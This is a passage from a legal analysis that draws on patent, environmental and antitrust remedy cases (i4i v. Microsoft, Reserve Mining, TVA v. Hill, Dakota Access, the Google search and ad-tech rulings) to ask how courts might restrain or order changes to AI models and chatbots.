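i4i, a small Canadian software company, had better luck in 2009. Its patent covered a way of editing documents with custom XML, which are labels that users define to tell a computer what each piece of text is, such as a name or an address. i4i sold an add-on for Microsoft Word that did this until Microsoft built a similar editor into Word itself. A jury awarded i4i $200 million, and Judge Davis added $40 million and an injunction. In the Federal Circuit's *I4I v. Microsoft* (2009), the appeals court upheld all three.

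Word was about as popular as Windows, but i4i had lost customers and had to change its whole business, and money could not easily repair that harm. The balance of hardships also favoured i4i, because its business depended almost entirely on the patent, while the infringing editor was one of thousands of features in Word and few customers used it. The Federal Circuit refused to count the cost of redesigning Word in Microsoft's favour, because an infringer should not benefit from building its product around the infringement. The same reasoning would weaken an AI company's argument about the cost of retraining a model, at least where the model itself was unlawful.

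The injunction was also much milder than the one z4 had wanted. It stopped Microsoft from selling copies of Word with the editor, but anyone who already had such a copy could keep using it and get technical support. The Federal Circuit relied heavily on this exemption when it considered the public interest. Pizzi describes similar exceptions in a 1987 case about blood tests, where the court excluded certain cancer patients from the injunction and left out hepatitis tests because no substitute was on the market.

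Seaman counts i4i among the four patent assertion entities that won injunctions, even though i4i sold software. He notes that these four had generally tried to sell a product. A firm that had never tried would presumably win injunctions less than 16% of the time.

Microsoft complied by removing the feature. Copies of Word that it distributed after 10 January 2010 could still open documents with custom XML labels, but they deleted the labels, as Microsoft explained to customers. Sales continued without interruption. In Microsoft's *What is "Custom XML?"* (2009), an employee recommended another Word feature with much the same function. Some software developers who had built products on the labels complained in the comments, and one warned that the update would stop such products from working. The order therefore hurt some people who depended on Word, but they were a small group and most had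 an alternative.

### Delays and continuing royalties

A delayed injunction takes effect only after a set period, so that the defendant or its customers can adapt. Judge Davis gave Microsoft 60 days. The Federal Circuit extended this to five months because the only evidence on timing was a Microsoft employee's estimate that compliance would take at least that long. Microsoft may have needed less time. InternetNews' *Microsoft Began Removing Word 2007 Code Early* reports that the company already had an update for computer makers in October 2009, about two months after Judge Davis's order. A judge who asks an AI company how long it needs to retrain a model will also have to rely on the company's own estimate, so a plaintiff would be wise to bring an expert with a competing one.

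*Broadcom v. Qualcomm* (2008) involved a longer delay. A jury found that some of Qualcomm's mobile phone chips infringed patents belonging to its rival Broadcom. An immediate ban would have hurt phone makers and network operators that had designed their products around the chips, so at the end of 2007 the judge issued an injunction but let Qualcomm continue some sales until January 2009 if it paid Broadcom a royalty. The Federal Circuit approved the delay. When it decided the Word case a year later, it cited *Broadcom* for the principle that an injunction should strike "a workable balance" between the patent owner's rights and harm to the public.

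Businesses that build on an AI model are in much the same position as those phone makers, and a delay would give them time to switch suppliers. But AI models become outdated faster than phone chips did, so after thirteen months the company might well have retired the model anyway, in which case the order would have accomplished nothing.

A judge can also refuse an injunction and order the defendant to pay a royalty for as long as it keeps infringing. In *Paice v. Toyota* (2007), a judge let Toyota continue selling hybrid cars that infringed a patent if it paid $25 for each one. The Federal Circuit held that such a royalty may be appropriate in some circumstances, but told the judge to explain how he had arrived at the figure. A continuing royalty might suit a publisher whose articles an AI company has used without permission, since many publishers would have sold a licence. It would make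 little sense for a chatbot that encourages self-harm, because it would allow the company to keep injuring people as long as it paid.

### The Apple Watch

More recently, Apple removed a feature from the Apple Watch. In October 2023 the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can block imports, decided that the blood-oxygen sensor in some Apple Watches infringed patents owned by Masimo, a medical-device company. The commission cannot award damages and does not apply the *eBay* test, although it must consider public health and the effect on consumers. The president may veto its import bans, but the Biden administration let this one stand.

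Apple stopped selling two models shortly before Christmas. The Federal Circuit paused the ban on 27 December and let it resume in January 2024. Apple then sold the watches with the blood-oxygen feature switched off, while watches that customers already owned kept it. In August 2025, after customs officials approved a redesign, Apple restored the feature in a form where the watch took the readings and the owner's iPhone did the calculations. Masimo sued to challenge the approval. Buyers had gone without the feature for about nineteen months but could buy the watch for nearly all of that time.

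### Whether an AI model has removable features

In the Word, Qualcomm and Apple Watch cases, the orders took effect, and each plaintiff made products and wanted the infringement to stop. NTP, MercExchange and z4 mainly wanted money, and none of them obtained an injunction that took effect. This difference seems to have mattered more to the judges than whether the feature was easy to remove. Microsoft could have redesigned product activation in the z4 case, and eBay could have dropped its "Buy It Now" button in the MercExchange case, but the judges refused to order either change. Six cases are too few to settle the point, but they suggest that a state attorney general or an injured user, who does not want a royalty, has an advantage over a firm trying to sell a licence.

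Whether a company could remove the infringing feature mattered more to what happened after a judge granted an order. Microsoft and Apple could comply with little disruption to most of their customers, so neither the courts nor the government had much reason to intervene. RIM, which faced an order against its entire service, obtained a stay and the Justice Department's support.

Some parts of an AI service are as easy to remove as the editor in Word. A chatbot's web search, image generator, voice and memory of past conversations are largely separate programs or settings, and a company can switch one off while the rest keeps working. In May 2024, OpenAI withdrew one of ChatGPT's voices within days after the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like her, without cutting off anyone's access to ChatGPT.

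An ability that a model has learned is much harder to remove. Microsoft's engineers knew which code read the custom XML labels, but no part of a model's weights contains only its knowledge of one book or its skill at writing malware. The same weights contribute to many abilities, so removing one ability is likely to damage others. The company can retrain the model without the offending data or try machine unlearning, a group of methods that aim to remove the data's effect without full retraining. More often it will add a classifier that blocks certain requests or answers, as Anthropic did in June 2026 to get its two models back online.

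A classifier that blocks a chatbot's forbidden output leaves the ability to produce it in the model's weights. Whether that is an adequate remedy depends on the legal wrong. If the wrong is what the chatbot tells people, a reliable classifier does roughly what Microsoft's update did, because users no longer get the forbidden result. But if the company trained the model on data it had no right to use, the classifier only hides the evidence of that training.

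The exemption for existing users, which limited the disruption from the Word order, is also hard to copy for a chatbot. Existing customers ran Word on their own computers, so Microsoft could leave those copies alone. A chatbot produces each answer on the company's servers, so the company is in effect supplying the product again with every use. A judge could exempt people who already have accounts, but for a service with hundreds of millions of users this would leave most of the harm in place.

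## Environmental cases: factories, dams, pipelines and planted crops

Environmental cases are a better guide than the patent cases to a lawsuit over a dangerous AI system. Pollution can harm the health of people who live nearby, and judges often have to rule while scientists still disagree about the danger. The defendant may also be the main employer in its area or supply something that would be hard to replace.

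### The cement plant that paid to keep polluting

Seven landowners near Albany, New York, sued a cement company over the dirt, smoke and vibration from its plant. The company had invested more than $45 million in the plant and employed over 300 people there. The trial judge put the landowners' permanent losses at $185,000 in total.

Until 1970, New York courts granted an injunction whenever a nuisance did substantial damage, however much the order would cost the defendant. They once enforced this rule against a pulp mill worth more than a million dollars to protect one farmer downstream. In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970), a majority of the New York Court of Appeals abandoned the rule because it would have closed the company's cement plant at once. The majority ordered an injunction that would end as soon as the company paid permanent damages to the landowners who had sued.

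Judge Matthew Jasen objected in dissent that this amounted to "licensing a continuing wrong". He argued that the company would have no reason to reduce the dust once it had paid. He preferred an injunction that would take effect in 18 months unless the company had solved the problem by then. The majority replied that a solution would depend on research by the whole cement industry, which one company could not hurry, and that if nobody had found one after 18 months, a judge would hardly be willing to close this plant while all the others kept running. AI companies could make a similar argument about jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), because every developer has trouble with them.

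The payment in *Boomer* would be harder to copy in an AI case. The cement company had a small number of known neighbours, and its payment bought a permanent right over their land that also bound later owners. Nobody can list the people a chatbot will harm next year, so the company could not pay them in advance. The majority also left public health agencies free to seek their own orders against the plant, so *Boomer* helps a company less when a state is suing it.

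### Reserve Mining: a possible cancer risk and 3,000 jobs

The Reserve Mining Company crushed low-grade iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed about 67,000 tons of waste into Lake Superior every day under a state permit. By 1970 it had invested more than $350 million, employed 3,367 people and produced about 12% of the country's iron ore. It had also developed the towns of Silver Bay and Babbitt, including their schools.

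The federal government sued in 1972 over water pollution, and three states joined the suit. In June 1973 the plaintiffs raised a possible danger to public health, arguing that the waste contained fibres much like amosite asbestos, which causes cancer in workers who inhale it. People in Silver Bay were breathing the fibres, and people in Duluth and other towns were swallowing them in their drinking water.

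Judge Miles Lord heard more than 100 witnesses over 139 days, but their testimony could not settle how dangerous the fibres were. Nobody knew how many fibres people were taking in or what level was safe. Asbestos cancers take at least 20 years to develop and the plant had opened in 1955, so the absence of extra cancers in the area proved little.

The court also commissioned a study of tissue from Duluth residents who had recently died. The plaintiffs' main medical witness, Irving Selikoff, had said beforehand that he would conclude the water had not been dangerous so far if the tissue contained no appreciable quantity of fibres. The researchers found almost none, and the plaintiffs argued that the samples were too small to prove anything. Lawyers could easily have the same dispute over safety tests that find nothing wrong with an AI model, unless both sides agree in advance what a clean result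 would mean.

On 20 April 1974, Lord ordered the plant to stop its discharges immediately, which in effect closed it. He found that the discharges substantially endangered people's health. He had also lost patience with the company, whose officials had testified that they had no plan for putting the waste on land. According to Time's *Pollution the Classic Case*, federal officials estimated that moving the whole Silver Bay operation inland would cost $187 million. Reserve's estimate was $575 million, which Lord called "blatantly inflated".

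The appeals court stayed Lord's order two days later. In June it extended the stay on condition that Reserve take prompt steps to reduce its pollution, and the Supreme Court twice refused to intervene. Four people involved on the state's side recalled in the Star Tribune's *Forty years ago this week* (2020) that the plant had closed for only several days.

In March 1975, the full U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit held in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* that Lord had abused his discretion by closing the plant at once. The judges wrote that the word "substantially" measured neither how likely the harm was nor how bad it would be. They thought the probability of harm was low for the water and somewhat higher for the air, and they weighed this against the "clearly predictable" economic and social effects of closing the plant. They also saw some merit in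 the steelworkers' union's argument that long unemployment might damage families' health more certainly than the fibres would.

The judges still ordered Reserve to end the pollution. They accepted that a reasonable medical theory justified the order, even without proof that anybody had fallen ill. The company had to start reducing its air emissions immediately, and the towns were to keep receiving filtered water. Reserve would get a reasonable time to move its waste disposal to land. If it and Minnesota could not agree on a site, it would have a year to close.

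The evidence against Reserve probably fell short of the likely harm that *Winter* requires for an early injunction, but the plaintiffs in *Reserve Mining* had already been through a full trial and proved violations of pollution laws. An AI plaintiff with proof of a violation could argue from this case that an uncertain but grave danger justifies a deadline for fixing the model, even if it does not justify switching the model off.

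Lord's order also seems to have changed the company's behaviour, although it closed the plant only briefly. Reserve had refused to cooperate before the order, but during the appeal it offered to spend $243 million on a disposal site on land and on reducing air pollution. The appeals judges counted this offer as a reason against immediate closure.

The rest of the case took five years. Lord held an irregular hearing the day after the appeals ruling. In *Reserve Mining Co. v. Lord* (1976), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit took him off the case for bias. His replacement, Judge Edward Devitt, set a deadline of July 1977 for the end of the dumping. Resources' *Another Round in the Taconite Dispute* reported that the appeals court upheld the deadline, along with $1 million in fines and costs.

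Minnesota and Reserve were still arguing about where the waste should go. The state wanted a site called Milepost 20, and Reserve wanted Milepost 7, which was cheaper to reach. *50 years of fighting for Lake Superior*, by MCEA, an environmental group that opposed Milepost 7, says the company threatened to shut the mine before it won in the Minnesota Supreme Court. The federal court then extended the deadline to April 1980 (*Reserve Mining Co. v. Herbst*, 1977). Reserve stopped dumping on 16 March 1980, a month early.

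Almost six years had passed since Lord's order. At its usual rate, Reserve would have put more than 140 million tons of waste into the lake in that time. The result was still fairly good, because the pollution of the lake ended and the jobs survived. But it depended on a known fix, and the dispute was mainly about cost and location. If a judge gave an AI company time to remove a dangerous ability from a model, there might be no known fix like Milepost 7.

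### Statutes that take the decision away from judges

Congress can take this weighing away from judges, and in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that it had. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, had almost finished the Tellico Dam when a scientist found a three-inch fish, the snail darter, in the river behind it. The dam would have flooded the fish's only known habitat. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 required federal agencies to make sure that their actions did not wipe out a listed species.

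The trial judge agreed that the dam would probably do so but refused to stop it. TVA had already spent $78 million, of which about $53 million would be wasted, and he thought such a law could not sensibly apply once a project was close enough to completion. An appeals court reversed his decision, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had treated the value of endangered species as "incalculable" and that judges had no authority to weigh it against the cost of a dam.

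Congress then changed its mind about this particular dam. In 1978 it created a committee of senior officials with the power to exempt projects from the act. The committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico in January 1979, because the dam was not worth finishing even on economic grounds. Its supporters in Congress slipped an exemption into a spending bill instead. President Jimmy Carter signed the bill that September, and TVA closed the gates in November. The injunction, which dated from 1977, had lasted less than three years. (The snail darter survived in other rivers, and the government took it off the endangered list in 2022.)

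Four years after *Hill*, the Court made clear how unusual that case was. The Navy used the island of Vieques, off Puerto Rico, for bombing practice, and some bombs fell into the sea. The Navy did not have the permit that the federal water pollution act required for discharging munitions there. The trial judge told it to apply for one but let the bombing continue in the meantime, because he found no harm to the water and thought an injunction would damage national defence. The appeals court read *Hill* as requiring an immediate halt.

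In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the trial judge, who had let the Navy keep training at Vieques temporarily while it sought a water pollution permit. The Court held that judges keep their usual discretion unless Congress removes it explicitly or by "a necessary and inescapable inference". It distinguished *Hill*, where only an injunction could save the fish. The water act aimed to keep water clean, the Navy had not polluted it, and the act could also be enforced through fines and criminal penalties. Puerto Rico's environmental board had already refused the Navy a certificate it needed for the permit, but the Navy did not leave Vieques until 2003, after years of protests.

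Judges have interpreted other strict-sounding statutes in the same way. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires public water systems that miss certain safety standards to install filtration. But in 2001 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit held that a judge could decline to order the authority that supplies Boston's water to build a filtration plant.

Congress could try to take away judges' discretion over AI by making a shutdown mandatory once a model crosses a stated threshold. Whether that worked would depend heavily on the law's wording. A law that required developers to have a licence and fined them for operating without one would resemble the water act, so a judge could let an unlicensed model keep running while its developer applied. A flat ban on operating a model with a specified ability would be closer to the statute in *Hill*. But Congress overrode the result in *Hill*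 within eighteen months of the Supreme Court's decision, even though the case concerned only an unpopular fish and a local dam. It would probably act faster if voters lost a service they used every day.

In *Winter*, the sonar case that set the test for early injunctions, the plaintiffs did not get even the milder order they asked for. The Navy planned 14 large exercises off southern California to train crews to find submarines with sonar, which can injure whales and dolphins. Its own assessment predicted about 170,000 disturbances of marine mammals, but the Navy said 40 years of such training there had caused no documented injury. The trial judge first banned sonar from the exercises. When the appeals court found the ban too broad, she allowed sonar under six conditions.

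The Navy accepted four of them but objected to switching the sonar off whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, and to reducing its power in certain water conditions. The Supreme Court removed both restrictions in 2008, reasoning that the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed the harm to the animals. An AI company that supplies the armed forces could make a similar argument against even a modest change to its model.

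### Alfalfa and sugar beets

New crops resemble AI models more than factories do in some ways, because they spread to thousands of users who build businesses around them. Monsanto engineered varieties of alfalfa and sugar beet to survive its weedkiller Roundup, and the US Department of Agriculture approved both in 2005 without a full environmental study. Organic farmers and environmental groups sued, fearing that pollen from the new plants would contaminate ordinary crops.

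In the alfalfa case, a judge in California cancelled the approval in 2007. He also issued an injunction against nearly all new planting in the country until the department had done the study. He let farmers keep the alfalfa they had already planted, about 220,000 acres.

The Supreme Court overturned the injunction by seven votes to one in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Overturns Nationwide Injunction on Roundup Ready Alfalfa*, 2010). Its main reason was that an injunction is an extraordinary remedy, which a judge should not add when a less drastic one is enough (JURIST, *Supreme Court strikes down injunction against genetically modified seed*, 2010). Cancelling the approval was enough, because nobody could lawfully plant the alfalfa without it. The ban on planting therefore remained in place, as Earthjustice's *Federal Court Orders First-Ever Destruction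 of a GMO Crop*, written by lawyers for the plaintiffs in the sugar beet dispute, pointed out. The department approved the alfalfa again in January 2011, so new planting had stopped for nearly four years even though the plaintiffs lost in the Supreme Court.

Sugar beet farmers adopted the new seeds much faster. By 2010 about 95% of the American crop was grown from them, and beets supplied about 44% of the country's refined sugar. Judge Jeffrey White had ruled that the approval of these seeds was unlawful too, but he refused a preliminary injunction in March 2010. In August he cancelled the approval and refused a permanent injunction, as Faegre Drinker's *Center for Food Safety v. Vilsack* (2010) reports. Farmers could still harvest and sell the beets already in their fields.

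Within weeks the department gave four seed companies permits to plant seedlings that would produce seed for the 2012 crop. The plaintiffs sued again in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and in *Center for Food Safety et al v. Vilsack* White ordered the seedlings destroyed. His order was specific, requiring the companies to plow the plants under by 4:00 p.m. on 14 December 2010 and government inspectors to visit every site within three days.

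The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit stayed the order and reversed it the following February in *Center for Food Safety v. Monsanto Company* (2011). The judges found almost no risk of contamination, because the seedlings could not flower before their permits expired on 28 February. The plaintiffs had complained that the department was splitting one process into small steps to avoid studying the whole. But their evidence of contamination concerned later stages of the plants' lives, and the judges considered only the stage that the permits covered. Earlier in February, the department had allowed farmers to plant the main crop under certain conditions, so they did not miss a season even though White had cancelled the approval.

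The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would make it harder to stop an AI model early. A model that is still in training has no users and may harm nobody, and a limited release to a few testers might look harmless too. If judges consider each stage separately, plaintiffs might be unable to prove likely harm until the general release, and soon afterwards millions of people could depend on the model.

### Dakota Access, and approvals that stay in force

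Courts normally cancel an agency's unlawful approval, but they sometimes leave it in force while the agency corrects its mistake. Lawyers call this "remand without vacatur". Under a test that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. set out in *Allied-Signal* (1993), judges consider how serious the mistake was and how much disruption cancellation would cause. In 2012, the Ninth Circuit left in place an invalid approval for a nearly finished power plant in California. Stopping the work would have threatened a billion-dollar project and 350 jobs, and might have caused blackouts.

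Courts applied both remedies to the Dakota Access Pipeline, which carries oil 1,174 miles from North Dakota to Illinois. It passes under Lake Oahe, the source of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's drinking water. Oil began flowing in 2017. That June, Judge James Boasberg found flaws in the Army Corps of Engineers' environmental review, but he left its approval in force while the Corps reconsidered.

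In 2020 he ruled that the Corps should have done a full environmental study. This time he cancelled the easement, which allowed the pipeline to cross federal land under the lake, and gave the company 30 days to shut the pipeline down and empty it. The appeals court stayed the shutdown before the deadline.

In January 2021 the appeals court agreed that the easement was unlawful. It reasoned that the duty to study a project first would mean little if companies could build first and have the study done later. But it reversed the shutdown order, because an order to stop the oil was an injunction and Boasberg had not applied the four-part test that *Geertson* required. He applied it that May and refused the injunction because the tribe had not shown that irreparable harm was likely. The pipeline was now crossing federal land without permission, so the Corps could have stopped it, but the Corps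 chose not to.

The oil kept flowing without an easement for almost six years. The Corps granted a new one in May 2026, as Steurer (2026) reported in *Army Corps grants final approval for Dakota Access Pipeline*. Its conditions include better leak detection, according to Insurance Journal's *US Finalizes Easement for Dakota Access Crude Oil Pipeline* (2026). The tribe filed a new lawsuit on 9 October 2026 to shut the pipeline down. By then, the government had approved nearly doubling the flow of oil, according to Mindock (2026) in *A decade on, Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sues to shut down Dakota*.

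Cancellation may also become rarer. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court said that a flawed environmental study does not necessarily justify cancelling a project's approval, unless a better study might have changed the agency's decision.

AI developers in the United States do not need a general licence to release a model, so a plaintiff usually has no approval to challenge and must ask for an injunction. A licensing law would give judges an approval to cancel. In the alfalfa case, cancelling the approval achieved most of what an injunction would have. In the pipeline case it achieved very little, because the oil was already flowing and the agency did not enforce its own rules.

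### Before and after deployment

None of these orders stopped a running operation for more than a few days. The longest interruptions affected a dam that had not yet opened and alfalfa that farmers had not yet planted.

| Case | Stage when plaintiffs sought the order | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| *Boomer* | Plant running | Nothing |
| *Reserve Mining* | Plant running | The plant for several days; dumping in the lake after almost six years |
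| *Hill* | Dam almost finished | The dam, until Congress exempted it |
| *Romero-Barcelo* | Bombing under way | Nothing |
| *Winter* | Exercises under way | Nothing |
| *Geertson* | Some alfalfa planted | New planting, for nearly four years |
| Sugar beets | Most of the national crop | No season of the main crop |
| Dakota Access | Oil flowing | Nothing |

The table exaggerates the pattern somewhat. It lists famous cases, and court orders that close small polluters and are never appealed rarely become famous. In five of the cases, the plaintiffs complained mainly that an agency had skipped a study or a permit, so they had less proof of harm than the family of someone injured by a chatbot might have. The military cases also involved national defence, which few defendants can invoke.

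Still, the timing itself probably mattered. Stopping farmers from planting the alfalfa took away an option, which hurt them less than destroying a crop in the field would have. Similarly, an order against a finished but unreleased AI model would hurt its developer and investors but few members of the public, unless the model updated a system people already relied on and they needed the update to keep their own products working. Sugar beet growers depended on the seedlings in a similar way, because they had largely stopped using conventional seed.

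In *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb Development* (1972), Arizona's supreme court ordered a working feedlot to move but made the plaintiff pay the cost. The plaintiff, a developer, had built a retirement town next to the feedlot, which held more than 20,000 cattle, and the residents suffered from the flies and the smell. The court made the developer pay because it had brought the residents there. A court could in principle make a plaintiff pay for an AI shutdown in the same way, though few plaintiffs other than a government could afford it. Only the feedlot's owner needed compensation in *Spur*, while an AI shutdown would also cause losses for the company's customers.

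## Antitrust cases: breaking up or restraining a dominant firm

An antitrust lawsuit accuses a company of unlawfully restricting competition. The best-known ones concern products that nearly everybody used, such as the telephone, Windows and Google's search engine, so judges have had to deal with far more widespread dependence than in the cement plant and sugar beet cases.

### Structural and conduct remedies

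An antitrust judge can impose two kinds of remedy. A structural remedy forces the company to sell part of its business or split up. A conduct remedy leaves the company intact but gives it rules to follow, such as a ban on exclusive contracts or a duty to share data with rivals.

Judges seldom consider shutting the product down, because that would not cure the harm. The complaint is that customers have too few choices, and a shutdown would take away the choice most of them had made. In the Google search case, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that the remedy should "pry open to competition" a market that a monopolist has closed. The remedy must not punish the company for its past or help one particular competitor.

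Hardship to the company is a weak defence, but courts give more weight to hardship for outsiders. Mehta cites a 1961 case in which the Supreme Court made the chemical company du Pont sell all the General Motors shares it had unlawfully acquired, regardless of the hardship to the company. When the Court ordered the break-up of American Tobacco in 1911, it wanted "as little injury as possible" to the general public.

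American Tobacco had grown by buying its competitors, and courts have mostly reserved break-ups for companies like that. A judge can split such a company roughly into the businesses it acquired, but a company that built its main product itself is harder to divide.

### The Microsoft break-up that never happened

In 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft over its treatment of Netscape's Navigator browser and Java, a system for writing programs that run on many kinds of computer. If enough programs had worked through Navigator or Java, people would have needed Windows less. Microsoft closed off the main channels through which the two products could reach users.

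Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found that Microsoft had broken the law, and on 7 June 2000 he ordered it to split into one company for Windows and another for applications such as Word. He suspended the split until the appeals were over and suspended the rest of his order two weeks later, so Windows users saw no change.

In June 2001 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, but it threw out the break-up order. Jackson had held no evidentiary hearing on the remedy and had not adequately explained his choice. The court also removed him from the case for giving secret interviews to reporters, much as Judge Lord had been removed from *Reserve Mining*.

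The lasting part of the decision is its requirement of stronger proof for a breakup than for a finding that Microsoft had broken the law. A judge could find a violation by inferring that Microsoft's conduct seemed capable of contributing significantly to its monopoly, but needed "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the two to break the company up. Jackson himself had found too little evidence that Navigator and Java would already have produced real competition if Microsoft had left them alone. If Windows would have dominated anyway, a breakup would take away a position Microsoft had earned lawfully.

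Google later argued that this standard requires proof that a company would have lost its monopoly without its illegal conduct. Mehta disagreed, reasoning that nobody can reconstruct how a technology market would have developed without the violation. The plaintiff's burden is therefore lighter than Google claimed, but Mehta's ruling shows that it is still heavy.

The Justice Department stopped seeking to break up Microsoft in September 2001 and settled with the company two months later. Half of the states still in the case held out for stricter terms, so a new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, tested rules similar to the settlement's in a contested hearing. She imposed them in 2002, and the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld them in 2004. The rules let computer makers install rival software without retaliation from Microsoft. They also made Microsoft disclose technical information that other companies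 needed to make their products work with Windows, although withholding it had not been part of the violation.

A technical committee of three software experts checked compliance at Microsoft's expense. Its members could read the source code, interview employees and investigate complaints. The court's final order barred anyone from using the committee's findings as evidence in an enforcement proceeding, so the government would have needed other evidence to prove a violation the committee had found. A similar committee could examine an AI company's training records and safeguards, but a plaintiff should try to keep that restriction out of the order.

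### Whether the Microsoft decree worked

The decree was fairly successful at making Microsoft follow rules, but compliance was slow. Microsoft's technical documentation was so poor that in 2006 the company agreed to redo much of it from scratch. The decree was due to expire in 2007, but several extensions kept it in force until May 2011.

The evidence that the decree restored competition is weaker. Windows still ran on roughly nine out of ten personal computers when the decree ended. Internet Explorer's share of web browsing fell from more than 90% to about half, mostly because of Firefox and later Google's Chrome. The Justice Department gave the decree some of the credit, and it may well deserve some, because Microsoft might otherwise have used Windows to obstruct the new browsers. But many people downloaded another browser because they liked it better. Smartphones then reduced the importance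 of Windows more than the decree did. Netscape, the company the violation had hurt most, did not benefit from these changes.

### Google's search engine

In August 2024 Judge Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. Google had paid phone makers, network operators and browser developers to make its search engine the default, under contracts that shut out rivals. These payments exceeded $26 billion in 2021, and Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022.

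The Justice Department and the states asked for a long list of remedies, and Mehta ruled on them on 2 September 2025.

| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Sale of the Chrome browser | Refused |
| Sale of the Android phone system if competition had not grown substantially in five years | Refused |
| Ban on nearly all payments for search placement | Refused for now |
| End of exclusive contracts | Ordered |
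| Sharing of search data with rivals | Ordered, but for less data |
| Supply of search results and ads to rivals | Ordered, mostly on ordinary commercial terms |
| Screens asking users to choose a search engine | Refused |
| Rules against retaliation and evasion | Refused as too vague |
| Up to ten years of supervision | Six years, with a technical committee |

Google had offered to end the exclusive contracts, so the plaintiffs' contested win was mainly the order that it share data and search results. The court refused to add a rule against evasion, which could weaken the order if Google complies as grudgingly as Apple did in the Epic case.

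Mehta refused the sale of Chrome partly because of the causal test from *Microsoft*. The illegal contracts had helped Google keep its monopoly, but so had the quality of its search engine, and after two trials he could not attribute enough of Google's dominance to the contracts. The government had also not shown that milder rules would fail. The case was about the American market, but more than 80% of Chrome's monthly users were outside the United States.

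He was also worried about the people who used Chrome. It relied on Google's servers, engineers and security systems, and an expert testified that rebuilding them would be "hard, if not impossible". Mehta expected a sale to leave users with a worse browser. This was a high price for a fairly small gain in competition, since the government's own economist had estimated that selling Chrome would move only 7% of searches to rivals. (Mehta did point out that courts can order the sale of an asset that a company acquired lawfully.)

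The ban on payments was harder to decide. Mehta thought the case for it was sound, because the payments gave Google's partners a strong reason never to switch. But without them, a phone maker could either keep Google as the default for nothing or accept less money from a weaker search engine. If most partners kept Google, the company would save billions of dollars and become even stronger. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, feared that it might go out of business. Executives from Samsung and several mobile networks warned of higher phone prices or smaller subsidies.

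Mehta could not say with certainty that these things would happen, but he wrote that the risk was "far from small, which is reason enough not to proceed". Under *Winter*, a plaintiff who wants an early injunction must prove that harm is likely, but an AI company might defeat a drastic remedy by showing only a substantial risk that the remedy would hurt users.

The violation had also partly created the partners' dependence on Google's payments. Google had used the payments to lock up the market, and the firms that received them became its best witnesses against a ban on them. Mehta understood that he was leaving in place the incentives that had frozen competition. If an AI company paid phone makers to build in its chatbot, they could become equally helpful witnesses for that company.

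No witness at the first trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Generative AI affected the ruling in two opposite ways. Mehta extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini app so that Google could not shut rivals out of the new market as well, but he found it easier to allow the payments because investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into companies that might challenge Google. He had little evidence that the market had actually shifted. Microsoft had added AI to its search engine, Bing, and to his knowledge Bing had not gained market share as a result.

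Melamed (2025), a legal scholar who had helped run the Justice Department's antitrust division during the Microsoft case, argued in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* that Mehta was right not to order a break-up. MLex reported that other critics of Google considered the ruling a cop-out that left an entrenched monopolist in place.

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the D.C. Circuit to reverse the decision on payments (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states complained that Google could still use its illegal gains to buy future defaults (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their brief). In October Google asked the court to overturn the monopoly finding itself (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). They jointly requested a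 hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

Meanwhile, Google and the government are still arguing before Mehta about what his order requires. Google has accused the government of demanding measures that go beyond it, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The dispute has continued for more than a year after the ruling, even though the order left every Google product running.

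### Google's advertising business

Google also lost a case about the technology that places advertisements on websites. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that it had illegally tied together AdX, an exchange that auctions advertising space, and DFP, the software publishers use to manage that space.

The government wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that picks the winner of DFP's auctions, and perhaps sell the rest of DFP later. Google predicted in a court filing that "economic chaos and technological dysfunction" would harm millions of advertisers and publishers (Google, 2025). Brinkema rejected all three proposals on 2 September 2026 (PPC Land, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*, 2026).

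Brinkema's reasons resembled Mehta's. According to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), she thought a break-up would be too complex and disruptive, and she criticised the government for not having found a buyer. Potential buyers had testified that they could not commit before inspecting the business. She also thought AI might disrupt the market for web advertising. Montoya, who supported a break-up, objects that Google had repeatedly replaced one abusive policy with another. If Montoya is right, rules about conduct will have trouble keeping up with new abuses.

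Brinkema had a practical reason to prefer conduct rules, which can start sooner than a forced sale. Digiday noted that a court would almost certainly have stayed a sale while Google appealed, and its *Ad Tech Briefing* (2025) estimated that the appeals could take 18 to 30 months. Brinkema's rules come with a monitor and a technical committee, and will last six years instead of the fifteen the government requested. They require Google to connect its products to rival systems on equal terms and to stop steering advertisers' bids towards its own exchange.

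The threat of a break-up may have drawn concessions from Google even though Brinkema did not order one. The Department of Justice (2026) says Google's executives kept offering new concessions while testifying, and that the company improved its offer again after the trial. The department has an interest in describing a partial defeat this way, but Google had good reason to make a milder order look sufficient.

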